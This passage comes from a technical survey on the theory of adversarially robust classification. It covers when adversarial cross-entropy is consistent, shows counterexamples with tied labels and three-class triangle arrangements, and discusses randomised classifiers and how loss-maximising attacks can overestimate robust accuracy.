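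Frank shows that, without an adversary, a margin loss is consistent exactly when its lowest conditional risk is below φ(0) at every uneven label split. Frank and Niles-Weed's condition for the adversarial case also requires this at the even split. The logistic loss fails this added requirement. Its lowest conditional risk is below φ(0) = 0.693 at every uneven split (for example, 0.673 when the labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4), but reaches 0.693 when the labels are equally likely.

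### Why the condition is sufficient

Frank and Niles-Weed show that when the inequality is strict, there are positive numbers c and δ such that any score between −c and c has a conditional risk at least δ above the lowest possible, whatever the label probabilities are.

They then look at the data after an optimal adversary has moved them. Any sequence that approaches the lowest adversarial surrogate risk must also approach the lowest ordinary surrogate risk on the moved data, so scores between −c and c become rare there. The adversary must also have almost nothing to gain from a different attack. Suppose an input with label 1 still has a score above c after the optimal move, but another move within the ball would bring the score to zero or below. That other move would raise the loss by at least φ(0) − φ(c), a fixed positive amount, so such inputs must also become rare. The robust error therefore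 approaches the error on the moved data, which in turn approaches its minimum.

The logistic loss has no such c because scores near zero are nearly optimal when the labels are equally likely. A small change in score can then turn a correct prediction into a mistake while hardly changing the loss.

The ρ-margin function behaves differently in the tied-label example. If the leading label changes anywhere in the ball, the adversary can bring the margin to zero or below for either label, so the loss is 1 for both. A classifier like h_a therefore always has risk 1, which is 1/2 above the lowest possible risk.

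For two classes and all measurable functions, Frank and Niles-Weed turn this into a bound with a factor of 1, showing that the excess robust error is at most the excess adversarial ρ-margin risk. Their proof starts from the fact that the ρ-margin and zero-one losses have the same minimum conditional risk for any probabilities of the two labels. A minimax theorem expresses each minimum adversarial risk as the outcome of an optimal attack followed by the best response, which implies that the two minimum adversarial risks are also equal. Since the ρ-margin loss is never smaller than the zero-one loss, subtracting the common minimum from both adversarial risks gives the bound.

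### From two classes to n

The tied-label example covers n classes, but its excess error is 1/n, which shrinks as n grows. The two-class failures also extend to any number of classes, and their excess error stays the same as classes are added.

Take any distribution in which only labels 1 and 2 occur. If label 1 is true, the cross-entropy at an input is

log( 1 + exp(−s) + Σ_{j>2} exp(h(x, j) − h(x, 1)) ),

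where s is again the score of label 1 minus that of label 2. As the other scores go to minus infinity, the last sum vanishes and the logistic loss remains. If every other score is at least B below the lower of the first two, the sum adds at most (n − 2)exp(−B) to the loss, at every input the adversary can reach.

Suppose that a sequence of two-class classifiers approaches the lowest adversarial logistic risk but not the lowest robust error. We can extend these classifiers to n classes by giving the other n − 2 labels, which never occur, scores that fall further and further behind. The adversarial cross-entropy then approaches the same minimum, and it can't go lower because the extra terms are positive. Each classifier's robust error stays the same because the other labels are never ahead. The lowest robust error also stays the same because predicting a label that never occurs is always a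 mistake.

For example, suppose two of ten labels have probability 1/2 each at the point 0. If h_a with a = 0.01 scores these two labels and the other eight each get a score of −10, the adversarial cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(0.01) + 8 exp(−10)), or about 0.6983, close to its lowest possible value of 0.6931. The robust error is 1, but its lowest possible value is 0.5.

So adversarial cross-entropy is inconsistent for every n ≥ 2. The same construction doesn't prove that a loss consistent with two classes is also consistent with three or more, which needs a separate proof.

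### No useful bound for convex losses

If a loss isn't consistent, it can't have an H-consistency bound that goes to zero with the excess loss. In *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds*, Awasthi and colleagues prove a version of this for smaller hypothesis sets. Zhong restates the theorem with these conditions:

- There are two classes.
- The auxiliary function Φ is convex and non-increasing.
- H contains the function that is zero everywhere.
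- For at least one input, some function in H predicts the same label with a positive margin throughout the ball around it.

Suppose the surrogate is the adversarial max, sum or constrained loss built from Φ, and an H-consistency bound with a non-decreasing function f holds for every distribution. Then f(t) is at least 1/2 for every t ≥ 0, so the bound would at best guarantee that even a classifier that minimises the surrogate perfectly is within 1/2 of the best robust error.

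Cross-entropy belongs to none of these three families when there are more than two classes. With two classes there is only one rival label, so the maximum and the sum each have a single term, Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)). This term equals the cross-entropy when Φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)). This Φ is convex and decreasing, so the theorem applies to two-class cross-entropy. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) use the same reasoning in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* to conclude that adversarial cross-entropy isn't H-consistent in general.

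In the proof, all the data lie at one input with two equally likely labels. By convexity, the zero function has the lowest surrogate risk, Φ(0). Its robust error is 1 because a tie counts as an error, while the best robust error in H is 1/2. So f(0) is at least 1/2, and so is f(t) for every larger t.

This argument depends on how one treats ties. Meunier and colleagues point out that if a tie is an error for both labels, the zero function makes every convex margin loss inconsistent even without an adversary. The proof would work just as well with γ = 0, even though cross-entropy has a bound of √(2t) there under the usual tie-breaking rule. The classifiers h_a avoid this objection because they have no ties. Their excess loss can be arbitrarily small while their excess error is 1/2, so f(t) is at least 1/2 for every t > 0 under either treatment of ties, as long as H contains functions like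 them. The two-label construction extends this result to cross-entropy with any number of classes.

Meunier and colleagues warn that adversarial training with an inconsistent loss can leave a network's robust error far above the best possible. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the lack of H-consistency may explain why networks remain much less accurate under attack than on unperturbed inputs. The inconsistency theorems don't establish this, because they show only that bad distributions exist, and photographs may not follow one. Some difference between the two accuracies can also be unavoidable with any training loss, as on the two-point data.

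## On which data does adversarial cross-entropy still reach the lowest robust error?

Adversarial cross-entropy fails to reach the lowest robust error when scores close to a tie are nearly optimal for the loss. If the lowest value of the loss is zero, such scores are far from optimal, and minimizing the loss is guaranteed to reach the lowest robust error for any number of classes.

### The log 2 bound

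The earlier bound on the error rate carries over to attacks. Cross-entropy is at least log 2 on every error, so the adversarial cross-entropy at x is at least log 2 whenever an attack within γ of x succeeds. Averaging gives

R_γ(h) ≤ R̃(h) / log 2

for every classifier, every distribution and every number of classes. An adversarial cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore caps the robust error at 0.1/0.693, or about 14.4%. A loss of 0.01 caps it at 1.4%, and a loss above 0.693 guarantees nothing.

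The bound can be loose. If the true label has a softmax probability of 0.6 throughout every ball, the loss is 0.51 and the bound on robust error is 74%, but the actual robust error is zero.

The inequality also gives a minimum loss for a known robust error. Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, cite an adversarially trained network that classified 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at γ = 8/255. Its adversarial cross-entropy on those images must have been at least 0.54 · 0.693, or about 0.37.

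### Separable data and scores that can grow

Suppose H contains a classifier h with zero robust error and continuous scores, and also contains t·h for every t > 0. Linear models satisfy the second condition if their weights are unrestricted, and so do networks with an unrestricted last layer. Let m be the smallest margin of h in the ball around x. The classifier t·h has a margin of at least tm there, so its loss is at most

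log( 1 + (n − 1) exp(−tm) ).

With ten classes and m = 1, this is 1.46 at t = 1, 0.059 at t = 5 and 0.0004 at t = 10. The loss tends to zero at every input and never exceeds log n, so its average also tends to zero. Both lowest risks in H are then zero, and the log 2 bound becomes an H-consistency bound:

R_γ(h) − R_γ\*(H) ≤ ( R̃(h) − R̃\*(H) ) / log 2.

Adversarial cross-entropy is therefore H-consistent on robustly separable data, for any number of classes. The bound is linear, while the general bound without an adversary has a square root. Frank's risk bounds include the two-class version for all measurable functions, with φ(0) in place of log 2.

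On robustly separable data, a classifier with a high robust error always has a high loss. If the CIFAR-10 images came from such a distribution, the loss of the network with 46% robust accuracy would still be at least 0.37 above the minimum, and inconsistency couldn't explain the network's mistakes.

### When the weights have a fixed norm

The argument needs t to grow. If the weights have a fixed norm, the lowest loss in H stays above zero, and a classifier with robust errors can have a lower loss than one without.

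For example, take two classes in the plane and linear models with s(x) = w·x, where s is the score of label 1 minus the score of label 2. Let γ = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, and place the data as follows:

- 45% at (1, 0) with label 1 and 45% at (−1, 0) with label 2
- 5% at (0, 0.3) with label 1 and 5% at (0, −0.3) with label 2

If w has length one, an attack lowers every margin by 0.1. The direction (0.8, 0.6) leaves margins of 0.7 and 0.08, so its robust error is zero. The direction (1, 0) leaves 0.9 and −0.1, so its robust error is 10%. Their adversarial cross-entropies depend on the length of w:

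| Length of w | Direction (0.8, 0.6), robust error 0 | Direction (1, 0), robust error 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.107 |
| 50 | 0.002 | 0.501 |

When the weights have length one, every direction with zero robust error has a loss above 0.39, so minimising the loss leads to a robust error of 10%. When the weights are longer, a mistake adds much more to the loss than a correct prediction with a small margin does, so a direction with zero robust error has a lower loss than the one with 10%.

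A theorem by Awasthi and colleagues in their 2023 paper depends on the same restriction. It concerns TRADES, a training loss that adds to the ordinary cross-entropy a penalty for predictions that change within the ball. They prove that for linear models of length one, TRADES can fail to be H-consistent even on robustly separable data. In their two-class version, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−y·s(x))) + max_{x′} log(1 + exp(−s(x)·s(x′)/λ)),

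with y = 1 or −1 and λ > 0. If an attack succeeds, either s(x) already has the wrong sign, or s(x′) doesn't share its sign. One of the two terms is then at least log 2. So the log 2 bound holds for TRADES too, and the failure on separable data disappears once the weights can grow.

*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that, even without an adversary, a surrogate loss can be inconsistent over a restricted set of functions that contains the best predictor.

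The effect of a limit on the scores depends on its size. If ten scores must lie between −2 and 2, the cross-entropy can't go below 0.153, so the lowest robust error the log 2 bound can guarantee is 22%. With a range from −5 to 5, it is 0.06%.

### Are real images robustly separable?

If inputs from different classes are always more than 2γ apart, some classifier has zero robust error. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any number of classes, using a classifier that predicts the class whose region is nearest. An attack can move an input at most γ away from its own class, which leaves it more than γ from every other class.

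They also measured the smallest distance between images with different labels, in the maximum norm and with colour values between 0 and 1:

| Dataset | Usual γ | Distance needed (2γ) | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
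| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few conflicting duplicates and very noisy images.

These distances come from finite samples, and adding images can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports 0.27 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 0.88 for 10,000 MNIST images, both larger than the distances in the full training sets. For 10,000 traffic signs it reports 0.07, barely above the 0.063 needed at γ = 8/255. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distributions may contain closer pairs too rare to appear in the samples.

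Awasthi and colleagues argue that the data are separable because it is not hard to reach 100% robust accuracy by training a network on the training and test sets combined. If so, actual networks, and not just nearest-class rules, can separate those images, at least against the attack used. On that fixed collection, driving the adversarial cross-entropy to zero also drives the robust error to zero. But a network trained on the test images provides no evidence about new ones. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between robust accuracy on training and test images for several training methods, so fitting the sample is much easier than being robust on new images.

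### What label noise changes

With noisy labels, the lowest loss is no longer zero. Suppose ten classes are more than 2γ apart, but 5% of the labels are wrong, spread evenly over the other nine labels. The lowest robust error is 5%. The lowest adversarial cross-entropy is the entropy of the label probabilities, about 0.308. Dividing this by log 2 guarantees only that the robust error is at most 44%.

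Adversarial cross-entropy is still consistent on this distribution, but for a different reason. The label probabilities are constant within each class's region, and the regions are far enough apart that a single function can give the best scores around all of them, so the minimizability gap is zero.

Suppose a classifier predicts a label other than the most probable one at some x′ within γ of x. The adversary may choose a different attack for each label and could use x′ for all of them, so the adversarial conditional risk at x is at least the ordinary conditional risk of the scores at x′. By the earlier analysis without an adversary, this ordinary risk exceeds its minimum by at least T₁(β), where β is the lead of the most probable label. Here β = 0.944 and T₁(β) = 0.566.

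The share of inputs with such an x′ is therefore at most the excess loss divided by 0.566. A loss of 0.318, which is 0.01 above the minimum, guarantees a robust error of at most 6.8%. The same reasoning works for any number of classes if the gap is zero and, at every input, one label is more probable than any other by a fixed amount. It doesn't cover classes that come within 2γ of each other, where the gap can be positive.

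### Two classes that an attack can mix

For two classes, an exact condition that also covers overlapping data depends on how many different classifiers attain the lowest robust error. Two of these adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier that matches them wherever they agree, whatever labels it assigns where they disagree, also attains the lowest robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all such classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

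Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that a typical convex loss is consistent for a distribution exactly when that distribution's adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The theorem has these assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the learner may choose any measurable function.
- The data have a density, so no single point has positive probability.
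- The loss is continuous and non-increasing, tends to zero for large margins, and is consistent without an adversary.
- Its lowest risk at an even label split equals φ(0), as it does for every convex loss.

The logistic loss satisfies the last two, so the theorem applies to two-class adversarial cross-entropy. (With three or more classes, uniqueness is no longer enough.)

For data with a density, uniqueness up to degeneracy means that the labels are almost never equally likely after an optimal attack. If they were tied on a substantial share of the attacked data, tiny scores that change sign could keep the robust error high there, as in the earlier examples. This can't happen if ties have probability zero, and the proof of that doesn't need a density.

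Whether adversarial cross-entropy is consistent can depend on the radius γ. Suppose two equally frequent classes are normally distributed on a line with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. At γ = 0.5, the best classifier has its threshold at 0 and a robust error of 30.9%. It is unique up to degeneracy, so adversarial cross-entropy is consistent even though the classes overlap everywhere. For two normal curves of equal width, Frank's condition is that γ is less than half the distance between the means, so here γ < 1. From γ = 1 on, the adversary can shift the two curves until they coincide. Always predicting label 1 and always predicting label 2 then both have the lowest robust error, 50%, but a classifier that mixes the two labels can be wrong on every example. If the curves instead have the same mean and different widths, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique at every radius.

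*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) also gives a distribution where uniqueness fails at every positive radius. The inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and label 1 has probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right. Without an adversary, the best threshold is 0. With an attack radius of γ = 0.1, every threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 has the same robust error. The adversary can change the prediction for the 10% of inputs within 0.1 of the threshold, and a quarter of the others have the less likely label, so the robust error is 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325. But if the predictions alternate finely between −0.1 and 0.1, the adversary can change them for all inputs between −0.2 and 0.2, and the robust error rises to 0.40.

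An optimal adversary can move inputs with label 1 to the left by γ and inputs with label 2 to the right by γ. Both labels then have density 3/8 between −γ and γ, so they are tied there. At γ = 0.1, the tie affects 15% of the data, even though neither label had a probability near 1/2 before the attack.

For other distributions, uniqueness fails only at isolated radii. In one of Frank's examples, label 1 has density (1 − x)/3 and label 2 has density (1 + x)/6 between −1 and 1. Uniqueness fails only at γ = √(3/2) − 1 (about 0.22), where the best threshold classifier and the classifier that always predicts label 1 have the same robust error. Frank notes that this pattern is common when one class is more frequent than the other, but there is no general test for uniqueness, especially with more than one input dimension.

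### How fast the robust error falls

Frank's 2025 risk bounds give rates for two classes, depending on how close the labels come to a tie after an optimal attack.

If the probability of label 1 after the attack always differs from 1/2 by at least α, the excess robust error is at most

(3 + √5)/2 · 1/(φ(0) − C\*(1/2 − α))

times the excess surrogate risk, where C\*(p) is the lowest conditional surrogate risk when label 1 has probability p. For the logistic loss, the factor is about 7 at α = 0.4, 20 at α = 0.25 and 130 at α = 0.1. It grows without limit as α approaches zero.

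The evenly spread example meets this condition if we pull its two halves apart, so that inputs lie only between −1 − δ and −δ and between δ and 1 + δ. For γ up to δ, the optimal adversary can leave the data unchanged, and α = 1/4. An excess loss of 0.01 then guarantees an excess robust error of at most about 0.2. This factor of 20 isn't the best possible here, since the argument for noisy labels gives at most 7.6. Frank also says the constant may be improvable.

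The condition has to hold after the attack. When the two halves touch, the original label probabilities still differ from 1/2 by 1/4 everywhere, but the attack creates exact ties, and consistency fails.

If the probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equal it only on a zero share of the data, a bound that shrinks more slowly applies. It depends on the share of attacked data whose probabilities lie within z of 1/2. For bell curves of equal width whose means are not too far apart, Frank shows that this share is at most proportional to z when γ is below half the distance between the means. With the logistic loss, the bound then shrinks roughly like the fourth root of the excess loss, up to a logarithmic factor.

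The constants are too large for practical use. With standard deviation 1, means 1.4 apart and γ = 0.2, the formula falls below 1 only when the excess loss is less than about 10⁻⁸. Frank leaves open how much these bounds could be tightened.

### Moving the threshold

Choosing the best decision threshold after training removes the two-class failures. Suppose the classifier predicts label 1 when s(x) is at least a threshold t, which need not be zero. Li and Telgarsky prove that for the best t, the excess robust error is at most √(1.5e), where e is the excess adversarial logistic risk. This holds for every distribution, whether or not its adversarial Bayes classifier is unique. For example, if e is 0.02, the excess robust error is at most about 0.17.

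The classifiers h_a from the tied-label example show why this works. With two classes, s equals a at the point 0 and −a everywhere else. Any threshold above a makes the prediction constant, which lowers the robust error from 1 to 1/2, the lowest possible.

Li and Telgarsky prove this by writing the adversarial risk as an integral of robust errors over all thresholds t, with weights for the two kinds of mistake that depend on t. A function with nearly the lowest risk must therefore have nearly the lowest weighted robust error at most thresholds. Near t = 0 the two weights are almost equal, so some threshold there also gives nearly the lowest ordinary robust error. In practice, one would have to estimate the best threshold by attacking held-out data.

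### Guarantees for the training procedure

All of these results assume a low adversarial risk, and the known guarantees that gradient descent reaches one hold only under strong assumptions.

For linear classifiers, the worst attack has an exact formula. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) uses it to analyse adversarial training with two classes and noisy labels, assuming that the inputs don't concentrate too heavily near any separating line or plane. With Euclidean attacks and cross-entropy, training reaches a robust error of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the lowest robust error of any linear classifier. If OPT is 1%, √OPT is 10%. A non-convex sigmoid loss improves the guarantee to a constant times OPT.

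For attacks in the maximum norm, the cross-entropy guarantee is of order d^(1/4)·√OPT + d^(1/2)·OPT, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so d^(1/4) is about 7 and d^(1/2) is about 55, and OPT would have to be very small for the guarantee to be informative.

Li and Telgarsky study neural networks with one hidden layer, trained with the logistic loss on two classes. Their result allows noisy labels and general distributions, but it assumes that every training step uses the exact worst-case attack and that training stops while the weights are still close to their random starting values. The adversarial risk then approaches its lowest value over all measurable functions as the number of training examples grows, provided that the network's width and the training settings change at suitable rates. Together with the threshold result, this implies that the robust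 error also approaches its lowest value.

For a risk within ε of the lowest, the theorem requires a width that grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁸ and, at a fixed perturbation radius, a number of examples that grows at least as fast as 1/ε¹⁰. Halving ε thus requires at least 256 times the width and about a thousand times the data. Li and Telgarsky leave open whether a similar guarantee holds for the approximate attacks used in practice, or for three or more classes.

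## What changes when there are three or more classes?

With three or more classes, adversarial cross-entropy can be inconsistent even when the best classifier is unique. Frank's uniqueness theorem rules this out for two classes when the data has a density. The attack can also miss mistakes in a way it can't with two classes, because the input in the perturbation ball with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly even when another input in the ball is misclassified.

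### Three points on a triangle

Suppose three classes each have one point, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.8, and γ = 1 in the Euclidean norm. Classes 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Any two corners are less than 2γ apart, so the balls of radius γ around them overlap. But the centre of the triangle is 1.8/√3 ≈ 1.04 from each corner, and every other point is further than that from at least one corner, so no input lies in all three balls. Dai, Ding and colleagues analyse this arrangement for general weights in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023). They note that García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim found it independently in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022).

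Every two balls overlap, so at most one class can be robust, as in the earlier two-point example. The best choice is class 1, which gives a robust error of 0.60. Every classifier with this error predicts label 1 throughout the ball around the first corner, and its predictions elsewhere do not affect the error. The best classifier is therefore unique up to degeneracy.

To find the lowest adversarial cross-entropy, let q₁ be the lowest softmax probability of label 1 anywhere in the first ball, and define q₂ and q₃ in the same way. These are the probabilities that the classifier guarantees to the true labels under attack. The loss is

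−0.40 log q₁ − 0.35 log q₂ − 0.25 log q₃.

Where two balls overlap, the probabilities of their two labels sum to at most 1, so any two of the guaranteed probabilities also sum to at most 1. These are the only limits, because no input lies in all three balls. Dai and colleagues derive such limits for the zero-one loss and note that they also apply to cross-entropy.

Write ℓᵢ for −log qᵢ. The loss can be split into pairs:

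0.25 (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) + 0.15 (ℓ₁ + ℓ₃) + 0.10 (ℓ₂ + ℓ₃).

Two numbers that sum to at most 1 have a product of at most 1/4, so each bracket is at least log 4. The loss is therefore at least 0.5 · log 4 = log 2, with equality only if all three guaranteed probabilities are 1/2. (The Lagrange multipliers of the three limits are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. All are positive, which confirms the optimum.)

A classifier can get as close to this minimum as one likes by giving the two relevant labels nearly equal scores in each overlap and the remaining label a very low score. Suppose that one of the two labels is ahead by a small number a. The robust error depends on which one it is:

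| Ahead in balls 1 and 2 | Ahead in balls 1 and 3 | Ahead in balls 2 and 3 | Robust error | Loss, a = 0.1 | Loss, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.60 | 0.704 | 0.6942 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.709 | 0.6947 |
| 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.719 | 0.6957 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.744 | 0.6982 |

The losses leave out the remaining label's contribution, which tends to 0 as its score falls. All of them tend to log 2 ≈ 0.6931 as a tends to 0. In the last row, each label beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an attack succeeds on every example. When the leads are equal, this classifier has the highest loss, but with a = 0.001 its loss is 0.6936, lower than the best classifier's loss with a = 0.01. Adversarial cross-entropy is therefore inconsistent on these data.

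Frank's theorem assumes a density, which three single points don't have, but that doesn't explain the difference. If we spread each class evenly over a disc of radius 0.01 around its corner, any two inputs from different classes still have overlapping balls, no input is within reach of all three classes, and the calculation stays the same.

By comparison, two points with overlapping balls and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have only one constraint, q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1. The loss is lowest at q₁ = 0.6 and q₂ = 0.4, where it equals 0.673. The classifier then gives label 1 the higher probability in the overlap, which achieves the lowest possible robust error of 0.4. A classifier that isn't robust for class 1 has q₁ ≤ 1/2 and a loss of at least 0.693, so any classifier whose loss is within 0.02 of the minimum is robust for class 1.

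With two points, cross-entropy fails only if the weights are exactly equal. On the triangle, it fails for every choice of weights in which no class has more than half the total, because we can then split the weights into evenly matched pairs. If class 1 had a weight of 0.6, no such split would exist, and cross-entropy would again favour class 1.

The triangle also shows that a loss can be consistent under attack for two classes but not for three. The comp-sum loss with τ = 2.2 meets the two-class condition because τ is above 2. It equals (1 − q^1.2)/1.2, where q is the softmax probability of the true label. On the triangle, its average is 0.471 if all three guaranteed probabilities are 1/2, but 0.500 if q₁ is 1 and the others are 0. No other choice does better than 1/2 for all three, because minimising this loss means maximising a convex function, which reaches its maximum at a corner of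 the allowed region. The two labels are therefore tied again in every overlap. For these weights, minimising the loss favours class 1 only if τ is above about 2.32. For ten almost equally frequent classes whose balls overlap only in pairs, τ would have to be above about 4.3.

### Drawing the label at random

A randomised classifier assigns probabilities to the labels at each input and draws its prediction from them. The adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If qᵢ is now the lowest probability of drawing the true label, the robust accuracy on the triangle is

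0.25 (q₁ + q₂) + 0.15 (q₁ + q₃) + 0.10 (q₂ + q₃) ≤ 0.50.

Choosing between the two labels with equal probability in each overlap attains this bound. The lowest robust error is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.60 for a deterministic classifier. (Dai and colleagues print a formula for the lowest loss in this example that actually gives the highest accuracy. For these weights both are 0.50, so the slip doesn't matter here.)

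On the triangle, softmax outputs that nearly minimise the adversarial cross-entropy also give a nearly optimal randomised classifier. Even the rock-paper-scissors classifier has a robust error of only about 0.5025 at a = 0.01 if one draws labels from its softmax probabilities. But in the two-point example with weights 0.6 and 0.4, drawing labels this way raises the robust error from 0.40 to 0.48.

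The 0.50 figure is also an average over single draws. If the classifier draws a new label for every query, an attacker with five attempts on the triangle succeeds at least once about 97% of the time.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued in *Randomization matters* that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. Their defence reached an accuracy of 0.55 under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training. Such measured accuracies depend on how well the attack handles randomness. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) report in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later work found existing methods for building randomised ensembles more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

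*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two classes, for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. The deterministic classifier predicts label 1 wherever the randomised classifier's probability of label 1 exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each example, the share of thresholds at which some attack succeeds equals the randomised classifier's probability of error under the best attack. The average robust error over all thresholds therefore equals the randomised classifier's robust error, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average. With three labels, a single threshold no longer determines which label to predict.

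However, the deterministic classifier must be available to the learner. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a two-class example in which every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/3, while choosing between two of them at random gives 1/4. Each of the two can be fooled at the same data point, but no single perturbation fools both.

### Which data have this structure?

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) studies the difference between the best deterministic and the best randomised robust error for finitely many data points. Two points are in conflict if they have different labels and their balls overlap. A deterministic classifier can be robust on any set of points without conflicts, so the best one is robust on the conflict-free set with the largest total weight. A randomised classifier can guarantee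 each point some probability of being classified correctly under any perturbation, as long as these probabilities sum to at most 1 for any group of differently labelled points whose balls share an input.

A difference is possible for some choice of weights exactly when the points have at least one of two features:

- Several points are all in conflict with each other, but their balls have no input in common, as on the triangle.
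- The network of conflicts contains a ring of five or more points, odd in number, with no conflicts except between neighbours, or the mirror image of such a ring, in which conflicts and non-conflicts trade places.

For example, take five equally frequent classes arranged in a ring, with one point each. A deterministic classifier can be robust on at most two classes, which can't be neighbours, so its robust error is at least 0.60. A randomised classifier can achieve 0.50. This gap can't occur with two classes, which agrees with the threshold argument.

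The difference can be much larger than 0.10. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues place K equally frequent classes in K-dimensional space, each at the point one unit along a different axis, and choose γ so that the balls meet only in pairs. A deterministic classifier can then be robust for only one class, which gives a robust error of 0.90 with ten classes, while a randomised classifier still achieves a robust error of 0.50. They also prove that the difference can approach 1/2 when there are many more points than classes.

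The triangle can't occur in the maximum norm, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, because balls in that norm are cubes, and if every two cubes overlap, they all share a point. Rings of five can still occur. Changing the equal weights slightly makes a single pair of classes the best choice, but the lowest cross-entropy still requires a guaranteed probability of 1/2 for every class. So cross-entropy can fail in the maximum norm for the same reason as on the triangle.

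For general distributions, García Trillos and colleagues rewrite the adversary's task as a version of optimal transport, the theory of moving mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. Their version moves all the class distributions at once. Solving this problem and its dual gives an optimal classification rule and an optimal attack. On the triangle, the best attack follows the split into pairs. The adversary moves a weight of 0.25 from each of classes 1 and 2 into their overlap, 0.15 from each of classes 1 and 3, and 0.10 from each of classes 2 and 3. Two labels are then equally likely wherever there is data, so no rule, randomised or not, has a robust error below 0.50.

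For general data, one can't construct a best classifier input by input, so its existence isn't obvious. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) prove in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that one exists for two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) credit García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim with extending this to several classes. With several classes, the best classifier overall may have to be randomised, as the triangle example shows.

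Dai and colleagues also computed bounds on the lowest possible robust error for benchmark datasets. They found that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the best possible result with several classes than with two. Inconsistency is one possible reason, but optimisation and limited training data can also keep a network from reaching the optimum.

### When the highest loss is not a mistake

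Suppose label 1 is the true one, and a classifier gives three labels the following probabilities at two inputs within reach of the adversary:

| Probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | correct | 1.02 |
| 0.45, 0.55, 0 | wrong | 0.80 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can pick an input that the model classifies correctly and miss one that it misclassifies. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this for any large number of classes. A better search wouldn't help, because the attack has already found the exact maximum.

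The problem arises only with three or more classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a correct prediction can have a cross-entropy of almost log n, while an incorrect one can have a cross-entropy as low as log 2. Let L be the highest cross-entropy in the ball.

- If L is below log 2, the ball contains no mistake.
- If L is above log n, the input with the highest loss is itself a mistake.
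- If L lies in between, the ball may contain a mistake that the attack doesn't return.

With two classes, a prediction is correct if its cross-entropy loss is below 0.69 and wrong if the loss is above 0.69. With ten classes, a loss below 0.69 still guarantees a correct prediction, but only a loss above 2.30 guarantees a wrong one. An attack that maximizes the loss can therefore miss a mistake when the lowest probability of the true label, over all allowed perturbations, is between 0.1 and 0.5. The perturbation with the highest loss may leave the prediction correct while another one makes it wrong.

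When the surrogate loss is maximized exactly, the log 2 bound on robust error holds whether or not the attack returns a misclassified input. Robey and colleagues therefore go too far, in this case, when they conclude that replacing the zero-one loss with a surrogate voids all guarantees on robustness. However, the returned input does not reliably show whether the classifier is robust.

Experiments by Le and colleagues suggest how much this matters in practice. They attacked one ResNet-18 per dataset, with γ = 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The table shows each network's accuracy, in per cent, under three attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks.

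| Dataset | Maximising cross-entropy | Minimising the margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.39 | 56.01 | 55.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.55 | 27.90 | 27.68 |
| ImageNet | 29.36 | 25.66 | 25.26 |

The attack on cross-entropy overestimated the robust accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points compared with AutoAttack. The attack on the margin gave an estimate within half a point of AutoAttack's. Differences between the search procedures may explain part of this.

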